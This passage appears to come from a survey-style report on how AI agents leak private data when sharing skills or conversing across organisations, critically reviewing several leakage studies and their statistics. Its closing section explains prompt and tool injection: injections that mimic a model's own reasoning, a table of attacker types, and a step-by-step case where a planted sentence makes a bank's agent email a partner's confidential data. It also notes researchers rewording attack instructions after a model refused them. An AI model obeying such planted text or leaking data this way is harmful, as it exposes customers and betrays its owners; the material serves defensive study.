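The comparison with the naive summary favors the patch, because the summary stayed close to the wording of the record and its prompt did not ask for abstraction. Yang, Yao and colleagues attribute the tenfold reduction to their instruction to omit specifics. That is plausible, but a patch also differs from a summary in purpose and format. Running the same patch writer with and without the instruction would have isolated the instruction's effect.

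The scoring rule probably undercounts leaks. Requiring both judges to agree avoids false alarms, but it misses any paraphrase that only one of them notices. A detail that the first model failed to list, or labelled as necessary, could not count as a leak. The published 95% confidence interval for the patch, 3.9% to 6.5%, does not account for these errors. It also treats the 1,123 entities as independent, although details from the same record are likely to leak together.

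The server builds the library through its merged updates, yet 35 entities appeared in the library and only one in the updates. Yang, Yao and colleagues do not explain this gap. It is also unclear why merging would remove nearly all the leaks when the server's agent has instructions to copy successful patches whole. The library figure seems the safer measure of what agents continue to share, because they load the library when they work.

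### Why the public description scores higher than the patch

Yang, Yao and colleagues included the public task description, which represents what an outsider would know without seeing the patch, and intended it as a lower bound on the patch's score. It scored 22.53%, more than four times as high as the patch.

This is probably because the leakage rate measures what a text reveals by itself, and the patch does not include the description. Suppose a public notice reads "check the licence of Kestrel Shipping by 3 March", and the resulting skill reads "compare the licence with the registry entry". The skill omits two details from the record that appear in the notice, the company name and the date. A description is about one task, whereas the patch writer has instructions to remove details specific to that task.

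A patch that scores below the floor could therefore still tell an outsider something new. The overlap between the patch's details and the description's is unpublished, so the patch could reveal anywhere from 0 to 57 details that the description does not. The high floor also means that 253 of the "sensitive" details were available from text that the audit treated as public, so the label was applied rather loosely.

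The attacker's measured advantage depends on the baseline. Yang, Yao and colleagues subtract the score of an unrelated patch and get an advantage of 5 percentage points. An attacker who already has the description starts at 22.53%, and the patch would add between 0 and 5.08 points.

### Guessing the task and planting identifiers

In a second test, a language model tried to reconstruct the original task description from the patch alone. Yang, Yao and colleagues compared its attempt with the real description using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the embeddings of two texts point in the same direction. Attempts based on the patch scored 0.532, compared with 0.357 for those based on a patch from a different family and 0.799 for those based on the naive summary.

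Yang, Yao and colleagues conclude that the patch reveals minimally more than an unrelated one. Their numbers suggest otherwise:

(0.532 − 0.357) / (0.799 − 0.357) = 0.175 / 0.442 ≈ 0.40

The patch's cosine similarity is about 40% of the way from the unrelated patch's to the naive summary's. This is only a rough scale, but the patch evidently gives an attacker a fair idea of the task. That is hard to avoid, since a skill for checking business licences has to mention them.

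The benchmark contained no real personal data, so the third test used invented identifiers. Yang, Yao and colleagues planted six in each of nine task records: two names, an employee number, a number formatted like a US social security number, an email address and a project code. Each appeared in the user's request, the agent's reasoning and a tool's output. A model then turned the records into patches, and none of the 54 identifiers appeared in them.

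Zero leaks in 54 trials still allow for a substantial leakage rate. If each identifier leaks independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks is

(1 − p)⁵⁴

The test can exclude leak rates above about 5.4% with 95% confidence. A system that leaked one identifier in a hundred would pass 58% of the time. The trials were not independent, because the six identifiers in a record went through the same call to the model. If a record's identifiers were always kept or removed together, there were only nine independent trials, and the test excludes only rates above 28%.

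The planted identifiers were also easy to omit because they were irrelevant to the task. A harder test would plant a detail that makes the lesson more useful, such as the name of the one supplier whose invoices use an unusual date format. All nine records came from one family of tasks, salary modelling, and the agents failed every task in that family in the experiments with mixed models. Patches from successful tasks might retain different details.

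### Reconstruction attacks on Federation over Text

Federation over Text gives its agents less guidance on privacy. Its published prompts call for techniques that apply to similar problems and include no instruction about personal or confidential data. Yao, Rabbani and colleagues tested the traces from their 23 everyday tasks against an honest-but-curious server that tried to reconstruct the agent's input, including any attached documents.

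The attack uses two components built on a language model. One classifies the original input as a direct request, a role description, or a prompt containing examples or long background material. The other reconstructs the input. They exchange results for three rounds to improve the reconstruction.

Yao, Rabbani and colleagues scored the reconstructions by token F1, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's tokens that are correct) and recall (the share of the original tokens that the attacker recovered):

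F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reconstructions were also searched by hand for personally identifiable information. The table compares raw transcripts with six ways of sharing experience. ExpeL, CORAL and AWM, which are other methods for reusing agents' experience, all need at least some raw records.

| What the attacker saw | Token F1 | Personal items recovered |
|---|---|---|
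| Raw transcripts | 67.82% | 26 |
| ExpeL | 59.32% | 8 |
| CORAL | 56.78% | 0 |
| AWM | 49.38% | 5 |
| FederatedSkill | 20.34% | 11 |
| HyperAgents, a method for self-improving agents | 8.72% | 0 |
| Federation over Text | 16.38% | 0 |

Token F1 is a poor measure of privacy. Suppose an agent reads a 500-token application, and the attacker recovers only ten tokens, which give the applicant's name and the reason for rejection. Precision is 100% and recall is 2%, so F1 is about 4%. That is well below the 60% that Yao, Rabbani and colleagues cite as typical of a successful reconstruction, even though the attacker has learned the most sensitive part of the document. In their table, CORAL's text had a high F1 but revealed no personal items, while FederatedSkill's had a low F1 but revealed 11.

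FederatedSkill's own test found 0 of 54, compared with the 11 items found here. The two results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the tasks and models differed and a rival group ran the test that found the 11 items. Everyday office tasks may also contain personal details that matter to the work, unlike the planted identifiers. Even so, the 11 items are a reason not to rely on the zero.

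The attacker appears to have been weak. Given the traces of Federation over Text, it identified the type of input in only 3 of the 23 tasks. There were three types, so always naming the most common one would have been right at least 8 times. Something in the traces seems to have misled the attacker, and a better attacker might correct for this. The low F1 score is therefore only modest evidence that the traces are hard to invert.

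Yao, Rabbani and colleagues also tested separately for copied text. They pooled all the tasks into one document and all the traces into another, then listed every four-token sequence in each. The Jaccard similarity, the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences across both documents, was 0.006 for the everyday tasks. It was 0.000 when the merged library was compared with the tasks and their answers. These scores make wholesale copying unlikely, but a single leak would barely change a score computed over all the tasks. The test could also miss a copied name, because a first name and surname can be shorter than four tokens.

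At best, the attacker inferred that a task involved files with names such as "ai blog.txt". Yao, Rabbani and colleagues acknowledge that such a name reveals that the task concerned writing about AI. They don't claim a general privacy guarantee and note that traces can reveal a task's topic or structure even when they contain none of its text.

The prompt that merges the traces includes a sample trace in which an agent explains how it classified 50,000 chest X-rays with a particular kind of model and reports 94.2% accuracy. The sample insight that follows leaves out the X-rays and the accuracy figure and describes only the general method. Peers would receive only the insight, but the server would have read the full trace.

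### Shared prompts

*FedTextGrad*, an earlier method, has clients share prompts instead of skills or insights. *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a client improves its prompt on private examples. The model answers a question, a second model call evaluates the answer, and further calls turn the evaluation into written criticism and then into a revised prompt. After a few such steps, the client uploads the prompt. The server joins the clients' prompts end to end or has a language model summarise them, then sends the result to all clients.

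Chen and colleagues call privacy attacks an open problem and warn that an attacker could use the context in a prompt to uncover private information, but they did not measure leakage. Their experiments used public arithmetic, counting and reasoning questions, and they treat the server as a trusted third party.

The experiments suggest a conflict between accuracy and privacy. Joining the prompts end to end shows every client the exact wording of the others' prompts, but it gave the best accuracy on multi-step arithmetic, at 69% compared with 55% for summarised prompts. On the other two tasks, the difference was only two percentage points. Summarising also protects privacy less than it might seem to, because the instructions tell the model to merge the prompts "while preserving all original information".

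One published prompt shows how details from examples can end up in an optimised prompt. The task was to count objects, and the summarised prompt mentions guitars, violins and drums. If the private examples had been a hospital's patient notes, the same process might have put diagnoses in the prompt. How often this would happen is unknown.

### Instructions and filters

FedSkillGit supplements the model's own judgement with a filter. Each client first lists private values from its training data. A language model then replaces sensitive names, identifiers and system details in each upload with placeholders, and an auditor checks the result against the list. If any listed value remains, the upload goes back for another revision.

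With GPT-5.4-mini on a question-answering dataset, 81% of uploads passed the audit at the first attempt. Without the step that inserts placeholders, only 33% passed, and the rest each contained at least one listed value. The prompt for writing these unfiltered uploads had no instruction about privacy, which may partly explain the high failure rate.

Every upload must eventually pass the audit, but a pass means only that the auditor found no value on its list. FedSkillGit did not measure what got past the audit. Indirect clues to a customer's identity could get through, and so could the bank's own rules, which such a list would not normally include.

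How much private information a skill retains also depends heavily on what the owner asks for. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) examines persona skills, which a model writes from someone's private records so that an agent can act like that person. With GPT 5.4, the skill files retained 55% to 66% of the user's properties, depending on the method, and 88% to 92% for communication style. An agent using one of these skills correctly answered 56% of questions about the user.

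These figures show that a short skill file can hold a great deal of private information, but they don't predict leakage from ordinary work skills, because a persona skill is supposed to preserve personal traits. An entity-based audit would miss most of the private information in such a file, since a person's writing style is not a name or a number. If bank A's agent learned from one employee's emails to customers, its skill for answering complaints might reproduce that employee's style.

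*Federation over Harness* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) gives the server more control. The server's agent rewrites the clients' prompts and tools, including the part that writes the uploads, within limits set by a fixed guide. The guide forbids clients to upload copied task text, passwords or private file paths. An owner therefore depends partly on the server to write the instructions that protect the owner from it. Yao, Rabbani and Li found no personal tokens or passwords in the uploads but leave a full privacy assessment to future work. The server's software gained a mechanism to keep client identifiers and answers out of the shared library only in its eighth version.

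### What builds up over time

An honest-but-curious server can keep every patch it receives. FederatedSkill's server also writes notes about its clients, which add to this record. For one family of tasks, the notes show that the clients fill in Korean office templates with values that include ages, phone numbers and dates. The audit covered patches, merged updates and libraries, but not these notes.

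None of the audits tested what a server could infer about a client's business from a long series of uploads. If bank A's patches turn from local shops to ship registries and then to crew payrolls, the server may guess that the bank is moving into shipping finance, even if each patch passes an entity audit with a score of zero. FederatedSkill's audit sampled three rounds per client in each family of tasks, and a full run lasted only eight or nine rounds, so such compositional leakage had little chance to appear.

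*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related risk from logs of which skills an agent called, when, and with what arguments. Such a log amounts to "a detailed behavioral fingerprint" of the agent's user, from which an attacker could infer work schedules or financial activities. FederatedSkill's clients do not share these logs, but the server receives the order of their patches and the score for each task, which together give it a much coarser version of the same record.

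Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey of 180 sources. They argue that keeping conversations on the user's device does not limit disclosure through successive updates if summaries of those conversations enter a shared repository. They also describe attacks on agents' private memories, including MEXTRA, which extracts past interactions just by prompting the agent, and SPORE, which causes stored secrets to appear in the arguments of tool calls in later sessions.

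An attacker may want to know only whether a certain record exists. *MRMMIA* (2026) applies this attack, called membership inference, to chat agents by testing whether an agent's memory contains a candidate record. Bank C could use the same attack on a shared library to infer whether bank A's lessons came from a case involving Kestrel Shipping. The audits of FederatedSkill and Federation over Text did not test for this. They checked for details revealed in the text, but a lesson can closely fit one company's history without naming it.

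People outside the federation may be able to learn the content of a skill without seeing the file. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) presents SigLeak, an attack in which the attacker gives an agent harmless tasks and compares its visible steps with those of an agent that lacks the skill. The attacker uses the differences to write an approximate copy of the skill. Across five scenarios, agents with these copies succeeded 6.88 percentage points more often on average than agents with no skill. If bank C adopts a skill that bank A wrote, an applicant who can watch bank C's agent work might learn part of bank A's procedure.

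## Experiments on conversations between agents that hold separate data

Agents can leak private data just by asking and answering questions during ordinary work. In the experiments below, agents often shared more than the task required, and most leaks came early in the conversation. Leak rates range from under 1% to over 90%, partly because models behave differently and partly because researchers count leaks differently.

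Suppose bank A's agent asks bank B's agent to confirm that Olena Marchenko is a customer. It is over-disclosure if bank B's agent confirms this and adds, unasked, that she missed two loan payments. It is elicitation if bank A's agent asks about missed payments and claims that the identity check requires an answer. It is compositional leakage in a live conversation if someone combines individually harmless answers from banks B and C to learn a secret.

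### Turning contextual integrity into a score

Before researchers can count leaks, they must decide what information an agent should have withheld. Several of these studies start from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains that the theory judges a disclosure by its context, the roles of sender and recipient, and the norms for passing on such information, rather than by secrecy alone. For example, a clinic may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist who will treat the patient, but not to a bank that is considering a loan.

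In practice, the tests reduce this theory to a list. For each task, someone labels every fact about a person as appropriate or inappropriate to share, and the researchers then look for the inappropriate facts in the agents' messages. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, use labels that GPT-5 wrote while imitating people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. They calculate two rates for each conversation:

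leakage = inappropriate facts revealed / all inappropriate facts

completeness = necessary facts revealed / all necessary facts

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) had pairs of experts, such as healthcare compliance officers and financial auditors, rate which facts each task required. The median scenario has 29 sensitive facts, and the agents may share three of them. If any other sensitive fact appears, the whole run counts as a leak.

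Suppose bank A's file on Kestrel Shipping holds 20 facts, and bank B needs two of them. Bank A's agent sends those two and a director's home address. On the measure in *Loose Lips*, completeness is 100% and leakage is 5.6%, because the agent sent one of the 18 facts that bank B didn't need. The measure in *AgentLeak* counts the whole run as a leak.

This difference could explain much of the gap between the two studies' results, which are roughly 1% to 5% in one and 69% in the other. If each of the 26 forbidden facts in a median *AgentLeak* scenario had an independent 4.4% chance of leaking, the share of runs with at least one leak would be

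1 − (1 − 0.044)²⁶ ≈ 69%

The real average per fact is probably higher, because agents sometimes copy whole records, so that many facts leak together.

Both scores simplify the theory. Both give a home address the same weight as a diagnosis, and *AgentLeak*'s list of permitted facts is the same for every receiving agent. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) records who may receive each fact. El Yagoubi and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether permitted facts may appear in messages between agents. Their method allows it, but their definitions treat all sensitive data in such messages as unauthorised. If they applied the stricter rule, some of the leaks they counted were facts that the receiving agent needed.

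### What agents volunteer

*AgentLeak* has 1,000 scenarios, such as scheduling a patient's follow-up appointment, from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. They obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The table shows the share of two-agent runs with at least one leak.

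| Model | Final answer | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% |

A single agent leaked private data in 43.2% of its final answers, so delegating the work reduced leaks in the final answers. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that the coordinator's more structured instructions may partly explain this. But private data still passed between the agents. In one healthcare workflow, the scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, then gave the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

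An auditor who reads only final answers would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked. The paper reports that 41.7% of violations would be missed, but that figure is the share of all runs in which the final answer was clean and something else leaked. Since 68.9% of all runs leaked somewhere, the share of leaking runs missed is 41.7/68.9, or about 61%.

Attacks made little difference to how often messages leaked. Half of the scenarios contained no attack, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. A smaller test of harmless scenarios on four agent frameworks (software for building and connecting agents) found leak rates of only 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but the high leak rate in that experiment's attack-free runs contradicts this explanation.

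The two agents in *AgentLeak* work for the same organisation, so an unnecessary fact in a message might never reach an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat such a message as a breach of data minimisation, the legal principle of using no more personal data than a task needs, but do not claim that every such message also breaches confidentiality. If banks A and B exchanged the same message, the data would leave the organisation that held it.

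*Loose Lips* comes closer to that situation because each agent has its own private memory. Sharma and colleagues invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each. In each conversation, one person's agent contacts another's, which plays a role such as landlord or psychiatrist. The researchers combined the people with 49 tasks to create 4,410 conversations, which they ran on seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families.

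Over six turns, Llama 3.1 8B revealed 0.9% of the facts it should have withheld and 26% of the facts the task required. Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked 4.0% of the private facts, yet it shared only 41% of the necessary ones.

No model in the study combined high completeness with low leakage, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears because they measure capability by completeness, and an agent that simply talks more will score higher on both completeness and leakage. Also, within the Qwen3 family, the 30-billion-parameter model leaked less than the 4-billion-parameter models.

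Telling agents to protect privacy had very different effects in the two studies. In *Loose Lips*, the instruction explained contextual integrity and told the agents to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before sharing anything. It reduced leakage by about 61% on average and hardly changed completeness. In *AgentLeak*, a privacy instruction cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19% of runs, but leaks inside the system only fell from 31% to 29%. One possible reason is that agents are more careful with someone in an outside role than with a fellow agent on the same job. The instructions were also worded differently, so neither study can establish why the effects differed.

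In *Loose Lips*, leakage rose by 39% when another prompt stressed that the task must succeed, even though the same prompt told agents not to share private information.

### What a peer can draw out

The receiving agents in *Loose Lips* had no instructions to extract secrets, and changing the receiving model made little difference, with average leakage between 2.3% and 2.6% across five models. Three models were tested in both one-turn and six-turn conversations, and only Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked much more in the longer ones, where its share of inappropriate facts leaked rose from 1.6% to 4.9%. Qwen3-8B-Thinking stayed at about 2.4% and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1%. Leakage per turn usually peaked in the first or second turn. These results suggest that the senders volunteered most of what leaked.

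Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted conversations of up to 20 turns and sorted the turns by type. When one agent asked another to confirm a specific value, such as a suspected account number, the turn disclosed the protected value 26% of the time. No other type of turn did so more than 3% of the time.

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that tries to collect private data. They gave one agent a private document, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name and date of birth. A group of four to six agents then discussed a general question that did not require those details, such as what the certificate's identifying number is for. The agent seeking the data had instructions to ask for information and present its questions as necessary for the task. In pilot runs, the model often refused an openly malicious version of these instructions, so the main experiments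 used the cooperative wording.

The test covered 104 private items in 25 tasks, with up to ten rounds of messages. When four agents could all talk to each other, the attacker recovered 29.7% of the items with Llama-3.1-70B, 16.5% with DeepSeek-V3.1, 5.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 4.7% with GPT-4o. Dates, times and places leaked most easily. Names rarely leaked, and social security numbers almost never did. Most of the leakage happened in the first three rounds.

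These figures probably understate what the attacker learned. Liu and colleagues scored only the attacker's last message, so they missed anything it read earlier and did not repeat.

### Who is connected to whom

In *Topology Matters*, Liu and colleagues mainly studied how the pattern of connections between agents affects leakage. They compared six patterns, from a chain, in which each agent talks only to its neighbours, to a complete network, in which every agent talks to every other. With six agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the items in the complete network and 13.0% in the chain.

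The distance between the attacker and the target seems to explain most of this difference. The table shows results for the same model with six agents. In the chain, the target is at one end.

| Steps from target to attacker | Chain | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 3.5% | – |
| 5 | 1.3% | – |

In the published six-agent examples, direct neighbours leaked between 22% and 31% regardless of the network pattern. Average leakage is high in a complete network because all its agents are direct neighbours.

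The evidence is much weaker for the GPT models. GPT-4o leaked an average of between one and five of the 104 items in every pattern, so a difference of one or two items can change the ranking. With four agents running GPT-4o-mini, the complete network leaked less than a tree-shaped hierarchy.

Liu and colleagues advise designers to use few connections between agents, keep sensitive agents far from untrusted ones and restrict the agents at the centre. They did not test whether an existing system could follow this advice and still perform its task. The advice would also do little to help three banks that need to consult each other directly, because each bank's agent would be connected to the other two.

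Ogundoyin and Ikram studied how the connections between agents affect leaks when no agent seeks out secrets. They took 485 scenarios from *AgentLeak* and added agents that had no permission to receive the protected fact. With Qwen3-32B and the LangGraph framework, 61% to 63% of runs had a leak in every arrangement, but the arrangement affected who received the data. In runs without attacks, the protected fact reached at least one of the added agents in 35% of runs when a single coordinator directed six workers, 44% to 46% when all agents could talk to each other, and 50% in a hierarchy. Fully connected groups of four, seven and ten agents gave nearly the same result.

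The hierarchy was the worst arrangement here, but tree-shaped hierarchies were among the safest in *Topology Matters*. Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the experiment with AutoGen, a framework in which agents pass messages to one another, and the results suggest a reason for the difference. The table shows how often the fact reached an added agent in the hierarchy, by that agent's distance from the one that first had it.

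| Framework | At least one added agent was a neighbour | All added agents were two or more steps away |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| LangGraph | 55.9% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, a fact travels further only if every agent along the way repeats it, and often one does not. LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read, so distance gives no protection. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this explanation consistent with their data but not proven. If it is right, a designer can't tell much about leakage from a diagram of which agents talk to each other without also knowing what the software stores and shares.

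### How harmless answers combine

Suppose an outside payroll firm's agent holds the salaries of bank A's compliance department without names, and the bank's personnel agent holds the names in order of pay without amounts. Someone asks each agent one question.

| Agent | Its rule | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Never say what a named person earns | What is the highest salary in compliance? | €142,000 |
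| Personnel | Never give an amount | Who earns the most in compliance? | Dana Reyes |

The asker now knows that Dana Reyes earns €142,000. Both agents followed their rules, and neither could have detected the problem from its own conversation. If either had refused to answer, the salary would have stayed secret. Background knowledge can also replace one of the answers. A colleague who already knows that Reyes is the top earner only needs to ask the payroll agent.

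Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, write this as

s* = g(S)

where s* is the secret, S is everything the attacker knew beforehand plus all the questions and answers so far, and g is the reasoning that joins them. In the example, S contains an amount and a name that both refer to the department's top earner, and g simply matches them.

The study includes 119 scenarios in which an attacker can infer private information by combining answers from agents that hold separate data. In one, the first agent links customer numbers to names, the second links the numbers to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. Together, their answers let an attacker infer that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The study also includes harmless combinations to check that the agents still answer legitimate questions.

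The attacker, running on Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan that set out what to ask. Patil and colleagues therefore describe the results as close to an upper bound on leakage. They tested several ways for the defending agents to decide whether to answer:

- With plain reasoning, each agent thinks step by step about the question, using only its own data.
- With the theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimates what the asker already knows and wants to find out.
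- With self-voting, one agent judges the question several times and refuses if any of the judgements is negative.
- With the collaborative defence, all the agents share their records of questions and answers and vote, and a single objection blocks the reply.

In each cell below, the first number is the share of secrets the attacker failed to obtain, and the second is the share of harmless questions that succeeded.

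| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Collaborative | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no sign of protecting secrets. With Qwen3-32B, the asker failed to get 31.1% of the secrets and 31.1% of the answers to harmless questions. The two failure rates were also equal for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exchange may therefore simply have gone wrong in the cases counted as "blocked" secrets. GPT-5 did distinguish between the two kinds of question.

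Patil and colleagues favour the collaborative defence because it has the best average of the two rates, at 79.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Self-voting did slightly better with Qwen3-32B, and simply showing each agent its past questions and a list of sensitive combinations did slightly better with GPT-5.

The collaborative defence would also be awkward in a federation because banks would have to show each other the questions they had received and their answers, which may be confidential. It also relies on a list of sensitive combinations that the banks would have to draw up in advance. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that, of the controls they surveyed, only information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it may go, covers both compositional leakage and inferences across sessions.

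Ogundoyin and Ikram found no compositional leakage in the 172,949 pairs of agents they checked. Such leakage occurs when two agents' views together reveal a protected fact that neither view contains alone. A language model flagged 503 pairs, but manual checks rejected them all. In 443 of these there was no evidence of the protected fact's true value, and in the other 60 one agent already had it.

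The two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Patil and colleagues designed their data so that combining the pieces would reveal the secret, and they gave the attacker a plan for collecting them. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for accidental combinations in ordinary work, where many of the protected facts, such as social security numbers, could not be deduced from other records. They found none, which suggests that such accidents are rare in this kind of data but offers little reassurance against an attacker who knows which two questions to ask.

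### Filtering messages by recipient

A filter that checks only final answers does not stop leaks in messages between agents. In *AgentLeak*, such a filter reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% of runs but left internal leaks at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore built a second filter that masks forbidden facts in the agents' messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. However, this second filter appears to have used the benchmark's own list of private facts, whereas a bank's filter would first have to recognise such facts in free text.

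Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, includes that step. It works as follows:

1. It searches each message for sensitive values with pattern matching, a model that recognises names and similar items, and a language model.
2. It checks whether the recipient may have each value.
3. If not, it replaces the value. An account number becomes an encrypted number in the same format, a name becomes a consistent pseudonym, and a language model rewrites sensitive prose. If none of these works, the filter deletes the value.

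In 405 scenarios not used to develop the filter, RECONS reduced the share of forbidden values that remained exposed from 96.7% to 29.3%. Deleting every detected value, regardless of recipient, reduced it to a similar 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for RECONS.

That advantage rests on little data, since only ten of the 405 scenarios contained anything the agents were allowed to disclose. The paper also reports that 0% of permitted disclosures remained with no filter, which makes the measure hard to interpret because nothing had been removed. Knowing the recipient contributed little, since exposure rose by only 0.6 percentage points and all the permitted disclosures remained when Ogundoyin and Ikram replaced the recipient check with a fixed list of permitted facts.

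The filter's first step, detection, missed 95.5% of the forbidden values that remained exposed. Facts that depend on context, such as a legal strategy or an internal assessment, remained exposed 55.7% of the time. The filter cannot identify a recipient for tool calls, so it uses a fixed list for them.

### Older models and invented secrets

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and none of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models do not consistently leak less. GPT-5 protected far more secrets than Qwen3-32B under plain reasoning. But when Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated their LangGraph experiment with other models, GPT-5-mini passed protected facts to unauthorised agents in 57% to 66% of runs, compared with 21% to 24% for the older Llama-3.3-70B and 9% to 12% for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

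The surrounding software can affect leakage more than the model does. When the same model ran the same scenarios in eight frameworks, the share of recorded events that contained a leak ranged from 0.3% in Google ADK to 43.4% in AutoGen. A leak rate therefore describes a particular combination of model, software and task. *AgentLeak* and *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* use the same scenarios, so their similar findings are not independent confirmation.

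All five studies used synthetic private data, so the researchers knew exactly what each agent held and could trace a leak to its source. But a tidy list of invented facts differs from a real customer file, in which a remark in an old email might identify someone. A model may also treat an obviously fake social security number less carefully than a real one, or more carefully because it recognises a privacy test, so the studies could either overstate or understate how much real data agents would leak.

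The relationships between the agents were also artificial. In *AgentLeak* and the experiments built on it, the agents work together in one system. *Loose Lips* gives its agents separate memories, but they don't represent competing businesses or have contracts to respect. Bank B's agent might reveal less if its instructions identified bank A as a competitor, but none of these experiments tested that.

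## Threat models and attack experiments for prompt and tool injection

In the conversation experiments, agents mostly leaked data by volunteering it. An attacker can also cause a leak through prompt injection, called tool injection when the planted text is in a tool's description, schema or output. Attack success rates in the experiments below range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the harmful action and the software around the agent. Almost all of these experiments used systems with a single owner, so applying the results to separate banks requires some inference.

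### Why a model obeys text it should only read

An LLM receives its owner's instructions, the user's request, tool outputs and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of tokens. Developers add markers that label the role of each part and train the model to treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions. However, the markers are also tokens in that stream, and the model can ignore them.

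Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models track these role labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave the passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% after the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's. The model apparently identifies who is speaking mainly from the style of the text.

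Attackers can make prompt injections more effective by imitating the model's own reasoning. In one test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload the file. Injections without this imitation succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they reached 26%. When the page included the imitation, success rose to between 56% and 70%. Rewriting the imitation in a different style, with the same argument, cut its success from 61% to 10%.

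Ordinary injections followed the same pattern. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models often resist known attacks because they recognise them from training. If so, a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks with new wording.

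### Five kinds of attacker

The table sets out who might inject instructions into the banks' agents.

| Attacker | Controls | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants a document | A file, email or web page that an agent may read | Little about the federation, perhaps which search software it uses | To make an agent send out data or approve a bad application |
| Malicious tool provider | The tool's name, description, schema and outputs | The arguments of every call to the tool, and which other tools are popular | To collect data from other tools or alter their results |
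| Compromised peer | The messages and results that one agent sends | Everything its partners tell it | To make partners' agents disclose data or act outside their role |
| Dishonest client | The text updates it uploads and the success scores attached to them | The shared library and its own cases | To make other owners' agents follow a harmful rule |
| Dishonest coordinator | The merged text that each client receives | All uploads, and often each client's model and software | To steer a client's agent or make it reveal more |

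An outsider can gain some of a member's powers by compromising an honest member's agent. For example, if instructions in an applicant's document take over bank A's agent, banks B and C will receive its messages through the usual channel from a partner they trust, and bank A may not know that anything is wrong.

### How data leaves through a permitted tool

Suppose Kestrel Shipping applies for an account at bank A, and one of its owners is a customer of bank B. Bank A's agent is allowed to email applicants to ask for missing papers. The theft could then proceed as follows:

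1. The agent reads a company document that the applicant uploaded. A planted sentence tells it to include what it has learned about the owners in its next email.
2. The agent asks bank B about the shared owner, as it would in any such case. Bank B's agent answers that the owner missed two loan payments, and the answer enters the context.
3. The agent emails the applicant to request a missing certificate and includes bank B's answer.

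The applicant never accesses bank B's systems. The attack needs untrusted content, private data in the same context, and a permitted tool that sends text outside. Removing any one of these would stop it, but bank A's agent needs all three to do its job.

Each party's log shows something ordinary:

| Party | What it logs | Why it looks legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | An agent opened an applicant's file | This happens in every application |
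| Bank B | A partner asked about a shared owner | The partner has an open case and permission to ask |
| Email service | Bank A wrote to an applicant | Bank A does so every day |
| Bank A | All of these events | Each call used a permitted tool for an open case |

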